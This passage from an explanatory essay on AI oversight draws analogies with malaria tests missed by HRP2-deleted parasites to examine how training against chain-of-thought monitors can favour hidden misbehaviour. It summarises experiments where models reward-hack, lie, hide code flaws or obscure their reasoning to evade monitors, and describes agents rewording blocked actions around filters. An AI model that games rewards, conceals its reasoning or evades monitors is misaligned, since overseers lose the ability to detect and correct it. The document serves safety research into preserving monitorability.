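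These are judgements, not measured failure rates, and Dung and Mai describe the analysis as exploratory. Their table and text also disagree in places. In the table, they list one method, iterated amplification, as safe from deception and collusion between AI systems, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both. They also left monitoring out of the comparison, so a developer can't use it to choose which monitors to combine. Taylor lists the question of which monitoring methods share failures among the most promising research topics.

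A developer can start by running each pair of monitors on the same known cases of misbehaviour and counting how many both miss. If each monitor misses 100 of 1,000 cases and their errors are independent, both should miss about 10 of the same cases. A much larger number suggests a shared weakness, and reading those cases may reveal what it is. This result applies only to the kinds of misbehaviour in the test set. For example, two monitors might miss different simple hacks but both fail to catch a model that recognises when it is being watched.

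Monitors built by the same AI system can also share a weakness. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its models can't secretly pursue goals of their own. The reviewers objected that AI systems may help write the monitors, evaluators and logging software that later oversee AI, in which case the oversight is no longer independent. A model that wrote both a text monitor and a logging system could leave the same gap in both, and testing them on ordinary misbehaviour might not reveal it. To guard against this, a developer could keep at least one monitor that the model had no part in building and can't modify.

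## When treatment selects for silent forms: malaria tests and training against monitors

A model in training changes in response to its score. If that score depends on what a monitor detects, training can favour misbehaviour that the monitor misses. The pain relief trials have no equivalent of this. Morphine may dull the tenderness of an inflamed appendix, but examining patients doesn't lead to a new kind of appendicitis that hurts less.

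The malaria parasites mentioned earlier are a closer comparison. Treating only people who test positive allows parasites that the test can't detect to spread.

### Parasites that the common test misses

Most rapid tests in Africa for *Plasmodium falciparum*, the deadliest malaria parasite, detect a protein called HRP2 in a drop of blood. Clinics without a microscope can use these tests to decide who needs treatment. Parasites that have lost the HRP2 gene don't make the protein. Some tests also react to a similar protein, HRP3, but many of these parasites have lost the HRP3 gene too.

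Eritrea introduced rapid tests in 2006. In 2014 its malaria programme began to hear of patients who tested negative on them even though parasites were visible under a microscope. The health ministry ruled out poor storage, user error and faulty tests. *Major Threat to Malaria Control Programs by Plasmodium falciparum* (Berhane, Anderson and colleagues, 2018) then examined parasites from 50 patients at two hospitals. Parasites from 21 of 26 patients at one hospital (80.8%) and 10 of 24 at the other (41.7%) lacked the HRP2 gene. The HRP2 test missed all 31 of these infections and detected the other 19. Parasite counts were broadly similar in the missed and detected infections, so low counts don't explain the misses. The researchers chose the hospitals partly because their region had reported many false negatives, so these figures don't describe the whole country.

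Feleke, Reichert and colleagues (2021), in *Plasmodium falciparum is evolving to escape malaria rapid diagnostic tests in Ethiopia*, ran a much larger survey of 12,572 people with malaria symptoms at 108 health facilities near Ethiopia's borders with Eritrea, Sudan and South Sudan. Each person had two rapid tests, one of which could also detect a different parasite protein. The researchers estimated that HRP2 tests would miss 9.7% of *falciparum* cases because of the missing gene (95% confidence interval 8.5 to 11.1). The figure was 14.9% in Tigray and 1.1% in Gambella.

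The World Health Organization (WHO) advises countries to change tests once missing genes cause more than 5% of cases to go undetected. The replacement tests, which detect other proteins, tend to be less sensitive. If a replacement missed an extra 4% of cases, a country that switched when missing genes hid only 1% would miss more cases than before.

Smaller studies have found high rates elsewhere in Ethiopia. *Widespread pfhrp2/3 deletions and HRP2-based false-negative results in southern Ethiopia* (2024) reports that 47 of 249 samples were negative on HRP2 tests but positive by microscopy and a genetic test. *Molecular, Transcriptomic, and Proteomic Characterization of Plasmodium Infections that Evade Detection* (2026) reports that a rapid test missed 26 of 29 infections in the town of Mizan Aman, and that the parasites in 27 of the 29 samples had lost both genes.

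### Evidence that testing drove the spread

A high rate of missing genes doesn't prove that testing caused it. The best evidence comes from the DNA around the deletion. When a variant spreads slowly, reshuffling between generations changes the DNA near it. Feleke and colleagues found that parasites without the HRP2 gene had almost identical DNA in the neighbouring stretch, while parasites with the gene varied much more. This suggests that one version of the deletion spread recently and fast, and the researchers attribute its spread to the policy of testing before treatment.

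*Genomic Deletion of PfHRP2 and PfHRP3 in Plasmodium falciparum Strains, Ethiopia, 2009* (2025) reports that parasites with the deletion were already circulating before HRP2 tests came into wide use. The tests therefore didn't create the deletion, but they appear to have given parasites that carried it an advantage. Other causes are also possible. In Peru, the deletions emerged in places that had never relied on HRP2 tests, according to *Global risk of selection and spread of Plasmodium falciparum* (Watson, Tran and colleagues, 2025).

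A silent form becomes more common if the benefit of avoiding detection outweighs any disadvantage of being silent. Watson and colleagues estimate that parasites without the gene pass on infection 96.4% as well as ordinary ones. Suppose testing and treatment stop 30% of ordinary parasites from spreading in each round of infection. For every 70 new infections from ordinary parasites, the same number of parasites without the gene would cause about 96. The silent form's share would rise from 1% to 5% in a little over five rounds. If testing and treatment stopped only 3% of ordinary parasites, the silent form would slowly decline.

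In an earlier model, Watson, Slater and colleagues found that selection for the deletions was strongest where malaria is rare and many patients seek treatment (*Modelling the drivers of the spread of Plasmodium falciparum hrp2 gene deletions*, 2017). Where malaria is common, many people carry parasites without feeling ill and never take a test. The 2025 model predicts that the share of cases missed would take more than 40 years to rise from 1% to 5% in some regions of Central and West Africa, but less than six years in the most exposed regions.

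Eritrea is a partial test of what happens when the selection pressure stops. It withdrew HRP2 tests in 2016, and for six months clinics without microscopes treated people based on symptoms alone. In *Epidemiology of mutant Plasmodium falciparum parasites lacking histidine-rich protein 2/3 genes*, Mihreteab, Anderson and colleagues (2021) found that 67 of 715 infections (9.4%) sampled in 2019 lacked the HRP2 gene. This is not directly comparable with the 62% in the earlier hospital study, because neither of those hospitals supplied samples in 2019. In one zone with comparable figures, the share fell from 10.8% in 2013–14 to 6.4% in 2019, though different laboratory methods could account for some of the fall. Parasites lacking both the HRP2 and HRP3 genes still made up 7.6% of infections, so Eritrea could not safely go back to the old test.

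### How a penalty can reward silence

A developer who penalises detected misbehaviour creates a similar kind of selection. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued in 2022 that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly thoughts that are harder to detect.

Suppose a model is learning to solve hard coding problems. It earns one point for passing the tests and loses one if a monitor raises an alert.

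| Kind of attempt | Passes the tests | Triggers an alert | Average score without the penalty | Average score with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Conspicuous cheating | 100% | 90% | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Quiet cheating | 100% | 10% | 1.0 | 0.9 |

A common form of reinforcement learning has the model try each problem several times, then makes the attempts that scored above average more likely. Suppose 60% of attempts are honest, 39% are conspicuous cheating and 1% are quiet cheating. The average score is then about 0.23. Honest attempts score slightly above this, conspicuous cheating scores below it, and quiet cheating scores far above it.

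At first, honest work replaces most of the conspicuous cheating, because quiet cheating is still rare. The model behaves better and triggers fewer alerts. But quiet cheating has the highest score, so its share keeps growing and eventually overtakes honest work. The alerts stay low, so the developer can't tell from them when the model's behavior starts getting worse.

Honest work wins if quiet cheating scores less. If *h* is the share of problems the model can solve honestly, *c* the penalty for an alert, *d* the share of quiet cheating that the monitor detects and *f* the share of honest work that it wrongly flags, this happens when

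*d − f > (1 − h) / c*.

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.7, so the monitor would have to detect more than 70% of quiet cheating. Raising the penalty to five points would lower the requirement to 14%. But if the monitor flags quiet cheating no more often than honest work, no penalty is large enough. Making the problems easier to solve honestly also helps, because it raises *h*.

The result also depends on whether the model ever cheats quietly in training. If it never does, the score cannot directly reinforce quiet cheating, just as the tests in Ethiopia could not have favoured a deletion that no parasite had. But a neural network can generalise, so training can also produce behaviour that it never rewarded. The model could become quieter on tasks where nobody penalised anything.

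### Experiments with penalties on reasoning

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) was the first major demonstration that training against a monitor can produce hidden misbehavior. They trained a model on coding tasks where it could pass the tests without writing code that worked. A monitor read the model's chain of thought, and the model lost reward when the monitor detected reward hacking. The model learned to keep hacking without making it obvious in its reasoning.

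Baker and colleagues did not show the monitor the model's tool calls or code edits because they wanted to isolate the effect of pressure on the reasoning, though they acknowledged that showing it everything would be more natural. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises a comment by Josh Levy, who objects that the monitor's limited view made hiding the easiest way to score well. If the monitor had seen the actions too, the model might have found it easier to solve the problems honestly. The experiment therefore shows that a penalty can produce silence, but a penalty based on a better-informed monitor might not.

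Anwar and colleagues used a similar design with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on simple programming problems. They first fine-tuned the model on a few examples of hacking so that it would try both hacking and legitimate solutions. They then trained it with a penalty from a monitor that read only the prompt and the reasoning. Hacking fell for about the first 400 of 1,500 training steps, then returned while the monitor became less accurate. This matches the pattern in the arithmetic above, and the penalty would have looked successful if the trial had ended at step 400.

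They also trained models on hard mathematics problems and on translating theorems into a formal language. As mentioned earlier, the reasoning in these experiments became less informative even without a penalty, and adding one made this worse. The penalty slowed the increase in hacking, but the model still ended up hacking and was harder to monitor. Zhou and Tao's near-zero monitor scores, described earlier, show how little a developer might notice.

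A penalty on reasoning doesn't always have this effect. Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind, in *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict*, divide the reward into a part that depends on the output and a part that depends on the CoT. They predict the effect on monitorability from how the two parts relate:

- In conflict: the output reward favours something that the CoT reward punishes the model for writing about. If hacking is the best way to pass the tests and the model loses points for mentioning a hack, monitorability should fall.
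- Orthogonal: the two parts have little to do with each other, and monitorability should stay the same. A reward for writing the reasoning in plain English may be an example.
- Aligned: reasoning that earns the CoT reward also helps with the output, and monitorability should improve.

The researchers classified a set of training environments in this way before training language models in them. Rewards in conflict did reduce monitorability, although the models also struggled to learn to satisfy them. To use the framework, a developer must know what the output reward favours. If nobody has noticed that the tests favour hacking, a penalty on suspicious reasoning can look harmless even though it conflicts with the tests.

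### Losing the signal without grading the reasoning

One response is to grade only the model's outputs, not its reasoning. In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025) found that this can also obscure the reasoning, for two reasons. A model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may generalise and make its reasoning look safe too. And because the output comes after the reasoning, safe-looking reasoning may make a safe-looking output more likely, in which case training reinforces both. The researchers tested a remedy for each problem and got a better combination of monitorability and task performance than with ordinary training.

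Mitrani Hadida, Bhanji and colleagues (2026) found that when a model learns to obfuscate its chain of thought from output supervision, the obfuscation can generalise to unseen tasks. A developer who penalises bad outputs in one area might therefore lose part of the signal from the chain of thought in another. The parasites have no equivalent, because losing the HRP2 gene doesn't hide them from a test for a different protein.

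A flawed reward alone may make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three open models (gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model) on three tasks. For each task, they wrote one reward that matched the instructions and one that favoured something else. No monitor influenced the training. They then gave a monitor the model's reasoning and asked whether the model was pursuing the stated task.

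| Task | Instruction | What the flawed reward favoured | Hacking after training | Monitorability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Stay within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 100% | 0.08 to 0.31 |
| Judging | Score two answers that people liked equally | Preferring a Gemini model's answer to a Claude model's | 93% to 100% | 0.01 to 0.04 |
| Coding | Pass all the tests | Passing some tests and failing others | 59% to 67% | 0.00 to 0.27 |

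The ranges cover the three models, each averaged over three training runs. The monitorability score is a version of Guan and colleagues' measure, on which a perfect monitor scores 1. A second score, which measures how well the monitor could tell which reward had trained the model, never exceeded 0.34 in these runs. On average, the monitor flagged only 18% of hacks. The models trained on the correct reward hacked at most 15% of the time on coding and never on the other tasks.

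In their reasoning, the models wrote mostly about the instructions and rarely about what the reward actually favoured. A much stronger monitor raised the two scores by only 0.09 and 0.12 on average over a weak one, and detected no more of the biased judging. The main problem was therefore that the reasoning lacked evidence, which a better monitor could not supply.

The instructions contradicted the reward, which might have caused the low scores. To check, Yan and Hewitt repeated the writing task without telling the models about the word limit. One model's monitorability score rose from 0.23 to 0.37, and its second score rose from 0.34 to 0.51. These scores rose because the model listed the many topics it planned to cover, so the monitor could infer that the answer would be long. The other two models became harder to monitor, so the contradiction was not necessary for the failure.

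The study gives stronger evidence that monitorability was low than that it fell. Before a model learns to hack, it produces few hacks to test a monitor on, so there is no earlier, higher level of monitorability to compare with. The hacks were also simple enough to carry out with little written reasoning, and hacks that take a long chain of reasoning might be easier to detect. Finally, the flawed rewards favoured the wrong behaviour every time, whereas a flaw in real training might affect only some tasks.

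Xiong and colleagues found that training on results alone can also improve monitorability. But very hard training tasks brought almost no improvement in their experiments, and allowing longer contexts during training sometimes reduced monitorability even as performance rose. Cheating also has the greatest advantage on very hard tasks in the arithmetic above, because the model seldom succeeds at them honestly.

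### Reasoning that developers graded by mistake

OpenAI has a policy against directly grading a model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* (December 2025) argues, as Korbak and colleagues do, that reasoning stays informative when training never punishes a model for it.

In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that they had accidentally graded their models' chain of thought (CoT) during training. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, published in May, lists the affected models as GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.3 mini, GPT-5.4 mini and the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. Some of the models that scored their training attempts could read the CoT. OpenAI found the errors with a new automated system for scanning past training runs. The company saw no clear reduction in monitorability but could not rule out effects that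 are harder to measure.

OpenAI gave an early draft to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which published an assessment of the evidence. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI made three main checks:

- It compared graders that could read the reasoning with graders that could not, and found no easily measured difference in the rewards they gave.
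- It followed the monitorability score of Guan and colleagues through the affected stages of training, where it stayed fairly constant. It also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but did not rerun GPT-5.4 Thinking.
- It ran experiments that deliberately put pressure on the reasoning. All but one involved more affected samples than any of the released models, and the properties it measured did not change substantially.

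Redwood Research concluded that this removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about rare events. OpenAI used the affected grader in 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training attempts. If the model mentioned wanting power in one in a thousand of those, and the grader lowered its score each time, that would be only 15 attempts in a million, too few to change an average score. But frontier training is so large that this might still be enough to stop the model mentioning such goals, and a test built on ordinary tasks would not detect the change. The reviewer put the chance that training had suppressed this sort of warning at perhaps 3%.

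Even then, the model's reasoning would probably reveal a harmful action while the model was carrying it out, but the developer would know less about the model's goals. Later models trained on its text could develop the same problem.

Anthropic's errors affected a larger share of training. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error gave the training process access to the reasoning in about 8% of episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic also exposed the reasoning of an earlier model, Opus 4, apparently because it had not clearly decided whether to avoid doing so.

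Redwood Research argues that checking 100 random samples would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of samples are affected, the chance that a random 100 includes no affected samples is about 1 in 4,000. The same check would have had less than a 1% chance of finding the smaller error. An automated test that changes only the reasoning in a saved attempt and sees whether the score changes could check far more samples.

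Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the post, guesses that Anthropic's models reveal less of their thinking than OpenAI's do, but he doesn't consider accidental grading of that thinking the main cause. Claude models sometimes do their thinking in the output, which training does grade, and they may not distinguish strongly between thinking and output. If so, avoiding accidental grading would preserve only part of what the thinking reveals.

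### The case for training against monitors

Developers need to correct known misbehaviour, because users suffer when models oversell incomplete work, play down problems or cheat on tasks. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that all training for good behaviour relies on imperfect measures of it. For example, developers routinely have people or models grade final answers, even though these graders, like monitors, can be fooled. The essay quotes the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, who sees no fundamental reason to allow training on behaviour but forbid training on a model's internals. He thinks the decision depends on evidence that researchers don't yet have.

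Another researcher, Bronson Schoen, replies that a developer needs a detector that played no part in training. A developer who trains only on behaviour can still check the reasoning or the activations for problems, but one who trains on the activations and then finds nothing wrong in them has nothing left to check. Nanda answers that "internals" covers many kinds of evidence, which need not all fail together. He expects that a developer who trained against one fixed probe could usually build a new one afterwards. He is more worried about retraining the probe every hundred steps, because the model might then learn to represent its thoughts in a way that no probe can detect.

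The essay collects several experiments in which stronger or more varied detectors did better:

- Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to insert hidden flaws into code while avoiding detection. When only one monitor was in use, reading either the code or the reasoning, the model's reasoning helped it succeed. When both were in use, it could not improve its success rate through reasoning without alerting the monitor that read the reasoning.
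- The research group FAR trained models with lie detectors that read internal activations, on a dataset where human raters preferred lies that went undetected. With detectors that caught fewer than about 70% of lies, models trained by reinforcement learning lied more than 85% of the time. With detectors that caught more than about 80%, they lied less than 25% of the time. Other training methods, and a strong penalty for drifting away from an honest starting model, also led to more honesty.
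- FAR later trained models on coding tasks where they naturally learned to hardcode answers. Training against a deception probe sometimes produced concealment, but a large enough penalty for both deception and drift produced honest models.

These results are consistent with the arithmetic, in which a penalty works if the detector catches enough of the quiet misbehaviour, but they also show why a penalty is hard to rely on. FAR could measure its detectors' sensitivity because it knew which statements were lies. A developer usually measures sensitivity on misbehaviour already found, which may be the most conspicuous kind. A detector that catches 80% of known cases could catch far fewer of the cases that training would select for. A model that lies in almost a quarter of its answers is also far from safe.

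A detector can be useful without being part of the reward. Matt MacDermott, whose argument the essay summarises, imagines that 90% of the training methods on a list produce misaligned models, and that 90% of aligned models pass a certain test while 90% of misaligned models fail it. If a developer trains a model to pass the test, and passing without being aligned is easy, the chance that the model is aligned stays at about 10%. If the developer instead trains models without the test and discards those that fail it, a remaining model has a 50% chance of being aligned, because out of 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones and 9 of the 90 misaligned ones pass.

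Discarding models is still selection, but a weaker kind. The calculation assumes that the developer picks each new method without regard to the test results. A developer who adjusts the method after each of many failures gradually begins to train against the test.

When a monitor finds a hack, the developer can often repair the flaw that made it possible. Cheating in the earlier table would then fail the tests, whether or not the monitor could detect it. A bed net has a similar advantage over a rapid test, because it blocks parasites with and without HRP2. Discarding the attempts a monitor flags is less effective, because the hacks it missed remain in the training data. The essay also suggests describing the misbehaviour in general terms and teaching the model principles that rule it out, which may be less likely to encourage concealment than a simple penalty.

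### Restoring a lost signal

Like Bakker and Anwar in the work described earlier, Anwar and colleagues rewarded informative reasoning. For each attempt, they calculated how likely the model was to give its answer after its own reasoning, compared with how likely it was to give the same answer after the reasoning from its other attempts at the problem:

*reward = log P(answer | own reasoning) − log (average of P(answer | reasoning) over all attempts)*.

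If an answer has a probability of 0.8 after the model's own reasoning and 0.2 on average, the reward is log 4, or about 1.4. If the reasoning doesn't change the answer's probability, the reward is zero. Nobody has to label behaviour as good or bad. The researchers also adjusted for the length of the answer and capped the reward.

When the researchers added this reward to the monitor's penalty in the programming experiment, the Qwen model instead unlearned the hack, and the monitor stayed accurate. On the mathematics problems, hacking never took hold. On the theorem task, the reward reduced hacking but did not eliminate it. The researchers ran each experiment three times.

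They also used the method to repair the programming model that hacked most after training against the monitor. They trained it further with the new reward alone and a limit on how far its answers could drift. The monitor's accuracy recovered to about 79%, roughly its level before reinforcement learning. In another test, they first trained gpt-oss-120b to shorten its reasoning on science questions, from a median of 886 tokens (short pieces of text) to 256. A judge's rating of how fully the reasoning explained the answer dropped from 0.89 to 0.74. Further training raised the rating to 0.86 but lengthened the reasoning to 598 tokens. The model's accuracy on the questions hardly changed, so the main drawback was longer reasoning.

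Part of this recovery may reflect a drop in deception rather than an improved ability to detect it. In a third test, a model playing a customer-support agent had learned to hide a product defect and to leave the deception out of its reasoning. After the repair, the model disclosed the defect every time and the monitor was right in 100% of cases. This is a large improvement in behaviour, but because there was no deception left to detect, the monitor's perfect accuracy shows only that it raised no false alarms. Testing whether it would catch the deception if it came back would require a model that still deceives after the repair.

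Yan and Hewitt tried to make the hack appear in the model's reasoning. They gave another language model a sample of attempts with their scores, asked it to describe what the reward favoured, and kept the description that most improved an untrained model's score. They then restarted training with this description in half the prompts, and taught the model to reason the same way when the description was absent. The monitor's detection rate rose from 18% to 85%. The models still hacked 79% of the time, down from 87%, so the method made hacking much easier to detect but only slightly less common. A developer could use it to find a flaw in the reward, then fix it. The method also caused some false alarms, especially on the judging task, where the monitor flagged models that had learned the correct behaviour.

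Another way to keep a hack visible is to store what the model learns as text. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, left the model's network unchanged and had a second model repeatedly rewrite the first model's system prompt to raise its score. They tested this with Qwen3-30B-A3B in three settings: multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, conversations with users who held delusional beliefs, and word puzzles that required self-criticism. When the optimised prompts led to frequent hacking, they usually described the hack in plain language. Mentions of the hack appeared less consistently in the CoT of models trained by reinforcement learning.

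The developer can also delete the offending instructions. When Biddulph and Carroll had a language model do this, hacking fell and performance on the real task improved. In the main experiments they told that model which hack to remove, and in most of them they had also asked the prompt-writing model to look for hacks, so a developer with no suspicions might get a weaker result. They deliberately chose hacks that a model can carry out without written reasoning, which puts CoT monitoring at a disadvantage. Reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many model calls as prompt optimisation, so a developer could use prompt optimisation to look for flaws in the reward before training the network on it.

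## Deciding whether to apply, delay or refuse the mitigation

A developer who suspects that a mitigation hides misbehaviour must still decide whether to use it, usually before the evidence is complete. Doctors who write clinical guidelines often face the same problem and have developed ways to make firm decisions on weak evidence.

### How guideline panels decide

Many panels use a system called GRADE, in which they first rate the certainty of the evidence, from high to very low, and then decide how strongly to recommend the treatment. A strong recommendation, usually worded "we recommend", means that nearly every patient in that situation should get the treatment, while a conditional one, usually worded "we suggest", means that the best choice depends more on the patient. The designers of GRADE advise against strong recommendations based on low-certainty evidence, but they allow exceptions,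 such as when a patient may die without treatment. The sepsis panel's strong recommendation to take blood cultures before antibiotics is based on low-certainty evidence.

When the evidence is weak, the decision depends on what the patient loses by waiting and on whether a safer version of the treatment exists. The sepsis panel lets doctors hold off on antimicrobials when infection is unlikely. The UK's Association of Anaesthetists advises against dense, long-lasting nerve blocks but accepts weaker ones.

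### The reasoning behind early pain relief

Current guidance favours prompt pain relief, although the trials have not settled whether it affects diagnosis. Doctors have to weigh that uncertainty against the harm of withholding pain relief.

Delaying pain relief is nearly certain to cause harm, because the patient stays in severe pain. The harm from treating the pain is uncertain and probably small, and doctors can catch some errors later by scanning the patient or repeating the examination when the drug wears off.

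Guidance on pain relief also includes conditions. *Treatment of acute abdominal pain in the emergency room* (2014), a review of 84 papers, recommends starting adults on intravenous paracetamol, dipyrone (another non-opioid) or the opioid piritramide. Patients in moderate to extreme pain should get an opioid and a non-opioid together, and staff should keep reassessing the pain and adjusting the treatment. Reassessment improves pain relief and brings staff back to the bedside, where they may notice that the patient is getting worse.

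Delay is a reasonable choice more often for an AI model than for a patient in an emergency department. If a released model is already harming users, withholding a mitigation lets the harm continue, just as withholding morphine lets pain continue. But if the model is still in training, the developer loses time and money by waiting, and no user is being harmed. The developer can also often restrict what the model can do in the meantime.

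### Counting undetected cases

A developer can compare the benefit of a mitigation with the damage to monitoring by estimating how many cases of misbehaviour go undetected:

*undetected cases = N × p × (1 − s)*,

where *N* is the number of tasks, *p* the share in which the model misbehaves and *s* the monitor's sensitivity. Suppose a mitigation cuts misbehaviour from 1% of tasks to 0.4%, but the monitor's sensitivity falls from 90% to 60%.

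| In 100,000 tasks | Before the mitigation | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Cases of misbehaviour | 1,000 | 400 |
| Cases that trigger an alert | 900 | 240 |
| Undetected cases | 100 | 160 |

Alerts fall by almost three-quarters, and the model misbehaves less than half as often. Even so, 60 more cases go undetected. The mitigation breaks even on undetected cases when

*s after = 1 − (p before / p after) × (1 − s before)*,

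which here is 1 − 2.5 × 0.1, or 75%. In other words, the monitor's miss rate can grow by the same factor by which misbehaviour shrinks. This mitigation makes misbehaviour 2.5 times rarer, so the miss rate can rise from 10% to 25%.

A good monitor makes the test harder to pass. If the monitor had caught only 50% of the original 1,000 cases, 500 would have gone undetected. The mitigation leaves 400 cases, so fewer would go undetected even if the monitor caught none of them. If the monitor had caught 90%, a mitigation that blinds it would have to cut misbehaviour by more than 90% to reduce the number of undetected cases.

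### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats a detected case as harmless, which is true only if the monitor stops the action in time. Let *k* be the harm from a detected case as a share of the harm from an undetected one. Total harm is 100 + 900*k* before the mitigation and 160 + 240*k* after it. The two are equal when *k* is 1/11, or about 9%. If the monitor blocks actions before they take effect, *k* may be close to zero, in which case the mitigation increases total harm. If an alert reaches someone an hour after the agent has deleted the data, *k* is close to one and the mitigation cuts total harm by more than half. The developer therefore needs to know how quickly people or programs act on an alert.

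Cases also differ in severity. Suppose 50 of the original 1,000 cases are serious and the mitigation removes only minor ones. If the share of serious cases that the monitor detects falls from 90% to 60%, the number of undetected serious cases rises from 5 to 20. A developer should apply the rule separately to each level of severity and to each kind of misbehaviour that the monitor detects at a different rate.

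Researchers also lose evidence when there are fewer alerts. If one alert in 200 involves an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour, 900 alerts would include four or five examples on average, and 240 would include about one. The chance that researchers see no example, and so can't repair the fault, rises from about 1% to about 30%.

Finally, the developer never knows *s* exactly. Suppose the trial described earlier finds that the monitor catches 80% of 140 known cases after the mitigation. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 73% to 87%, or between 54 and 106 undetected cases, so the developer can't rule out a small increase from the original 100. If the monitor caught 80% of about 250 cases, the whole interval would lie above the break-even point. Both intervals are valid only if the known cases resemble the undiscovered ones and sensitivity doesn't vary much between training runs.

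The mitigation may also fail to reduce misbehaviour on new tasks while still leaving the monitor less sensitive. If misbehaviour returned to 1% and sensitivity stayed at 60%, the monitor would miss 400 cases, four times as many as at the start.

A developer can reasonably apply the mitigation if even a cautious estimate of *s* is above the break-even point. If *s* could be on either side of that point and the developer can contain the harm in another way, delaying and measuring again is better. If *s* is clearly below the break-even point, the developer should refuse the mitigation unless detected cases do so much harm that preventing them matters more.

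### An output filter that keeps a log

An output filter checks what a model has written and blocks harmful text or actions before they reach anyone. It doesn't change the model, so it is usually the easiest of the common mitigations to justify. Suppose a filter blocks 600 of 1,000 cases of misbehaviour, while a monitor checks every draft, blocked or not, and catches 90%. The developer still gets 900 alerts. If the filter and the monitor err independently, only 40 cases escape both. Even if they don't, the number can't exceed the 100 that the monitor misses.

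This depends on keeping the blocked drafts. If the monitor reads only what passes the filter, alerts fall from 900 to about 360, and the developer may conclude that the model has improved. The log should include everything the filter blocked, and neither the model nor its agents should be able to edit it. The developer should also test the model with the filter switched off. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company runs some of its safety tests without system-level safeguards to check the model's underlying behaviour.

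The filter's decisions should not be used in training. If a developer lowers the model's reward whenever the filter blocks something, the model may learn to produce harmful text that passes the filter.

The developer should stop an agent that keeps rewording a blocked action until it goes through, because the agent is learning from the filter what to avoid. OpenAI tests for a similar problem by denying an agent's action and checking whether the agent retries it or works around the refusal. A steady rise in blocked drafts is a sign that the model is getting worse, even if the filter is working well, and the developer should repair the model before giving it more freedom.

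### Training on final answers

Developers have to grade a model's answers to teach it to be useful and to stop misleading its users. Even though developers don't grade the reasoning in this training, the training can make the reasoning less informative, as described earlier.

Korbak and colleagues describe two less direct routes. If human raters see the reasoning, it can influence their preferences, and a reward model trained on those preferences passes that influence on to the model being trained. A developer who uses the reasoning only to find and fix flaws in training tasks may still, over many training runs, favour models whose reasoning reveals less.

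Reasoning is also becoming harder to separate from answers. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explains in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that models now reason while they use tools and communicate with people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those exchanges.

A developer should hide the reasoning from every person and program that scores the answers, save checkpoints throughout, and test the monitor at fixed intervals on cases that a hidden check has labelled. If the reasoning gets shorter while the model solves the same tasks, that is an early warning, though the model may only have become more efficient.

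The developer should stop if the monitor's sensitivity falls below the break-even point, but should find out what has failed before attributing the fall to the training. Bakker and Anwar distinguish three cases: the reasoning omits the information, contains it in a form others can't easily understand, or states it clearly but the monitor still gets the answer wrong. A better monitor can fix the third. If the information is missing, the developer needs to return to an earlier checkpoint or change the training.

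### A penalty on reasoning text

Developers may want to penalise bad plans in a model's reasoning because this addresses misbehaviour before the model acts. It may also help with tasks whose results are hard to judge, when the steps are easier to grade than the answer. Korbak and colleagues accept that this kind of supervision could make models reason more safely.

But the penalty acts on the same text that the monitor reads, so the model may learn to hide its plans, as in the experiments by Baker and colleagues. The penalty can then both damage *s* and destroy the usual means of noticing the damage.

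The default for a frontier model should therefore be to refuse, and to test the penalty on smaller models or on copies that nobody will release. A developer might go further if all of these conditions hold:

- A hidden check of the model's actions shows that misbehaviour has fallen.
- The reward for the final result doesn't favour the behaviour that the penalty punishes.
- At least one informative signal, such as a set of activation probes, has played no part in training.
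- The monitor's sensitivity stays above the break-even point in several training runs.

The developer should stop applying the penalty as soon as alerts fall faster than the misbehaviour found by the hidden check. Going back to a checkpoint from before the penalty is safer than trying to train the concealment away. Bakker and Anwar improved monitorability by training for it, but leave open how well the improvement holds up under further training or against a model that adapts to evade the monitor. The developer should also keep text written by the penalised model out of later training data.

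### What the field recommends

Korbak and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, recommended in 2025 that developers build tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards, and use them in decisions about training and release. They also said that developers who deploy a new architecture without a monitorable chain of thought should explain the decision in the system card. Korbak and colleagues would accept a small loss of monitorability if supervising the reasoning "dramatically improved alignment".

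These recommendations fit the rule, but they leave "small" and "dramatically" undefined. If a monitor's sensitivity falls from 95% to 90%, its miss rate doubles, so the mitigation has to at least halve misbehaviour to keep undetected misbehaviour from rising. A fall from 60% to 55% is also five points, but misbehaviour then has to drop by only about 11%.

Korbak and colleagues point out that accuracy alone doesn't show whether a monitor will prevent harm. A monitor with many false alarms can still be useful if the model can easily try again, and one that works in ordinary tests may fail against a model that is trying to evade it. They caution against firm commitments to keep the chain of thought as it is now, since these could rule out more effective safety methods.

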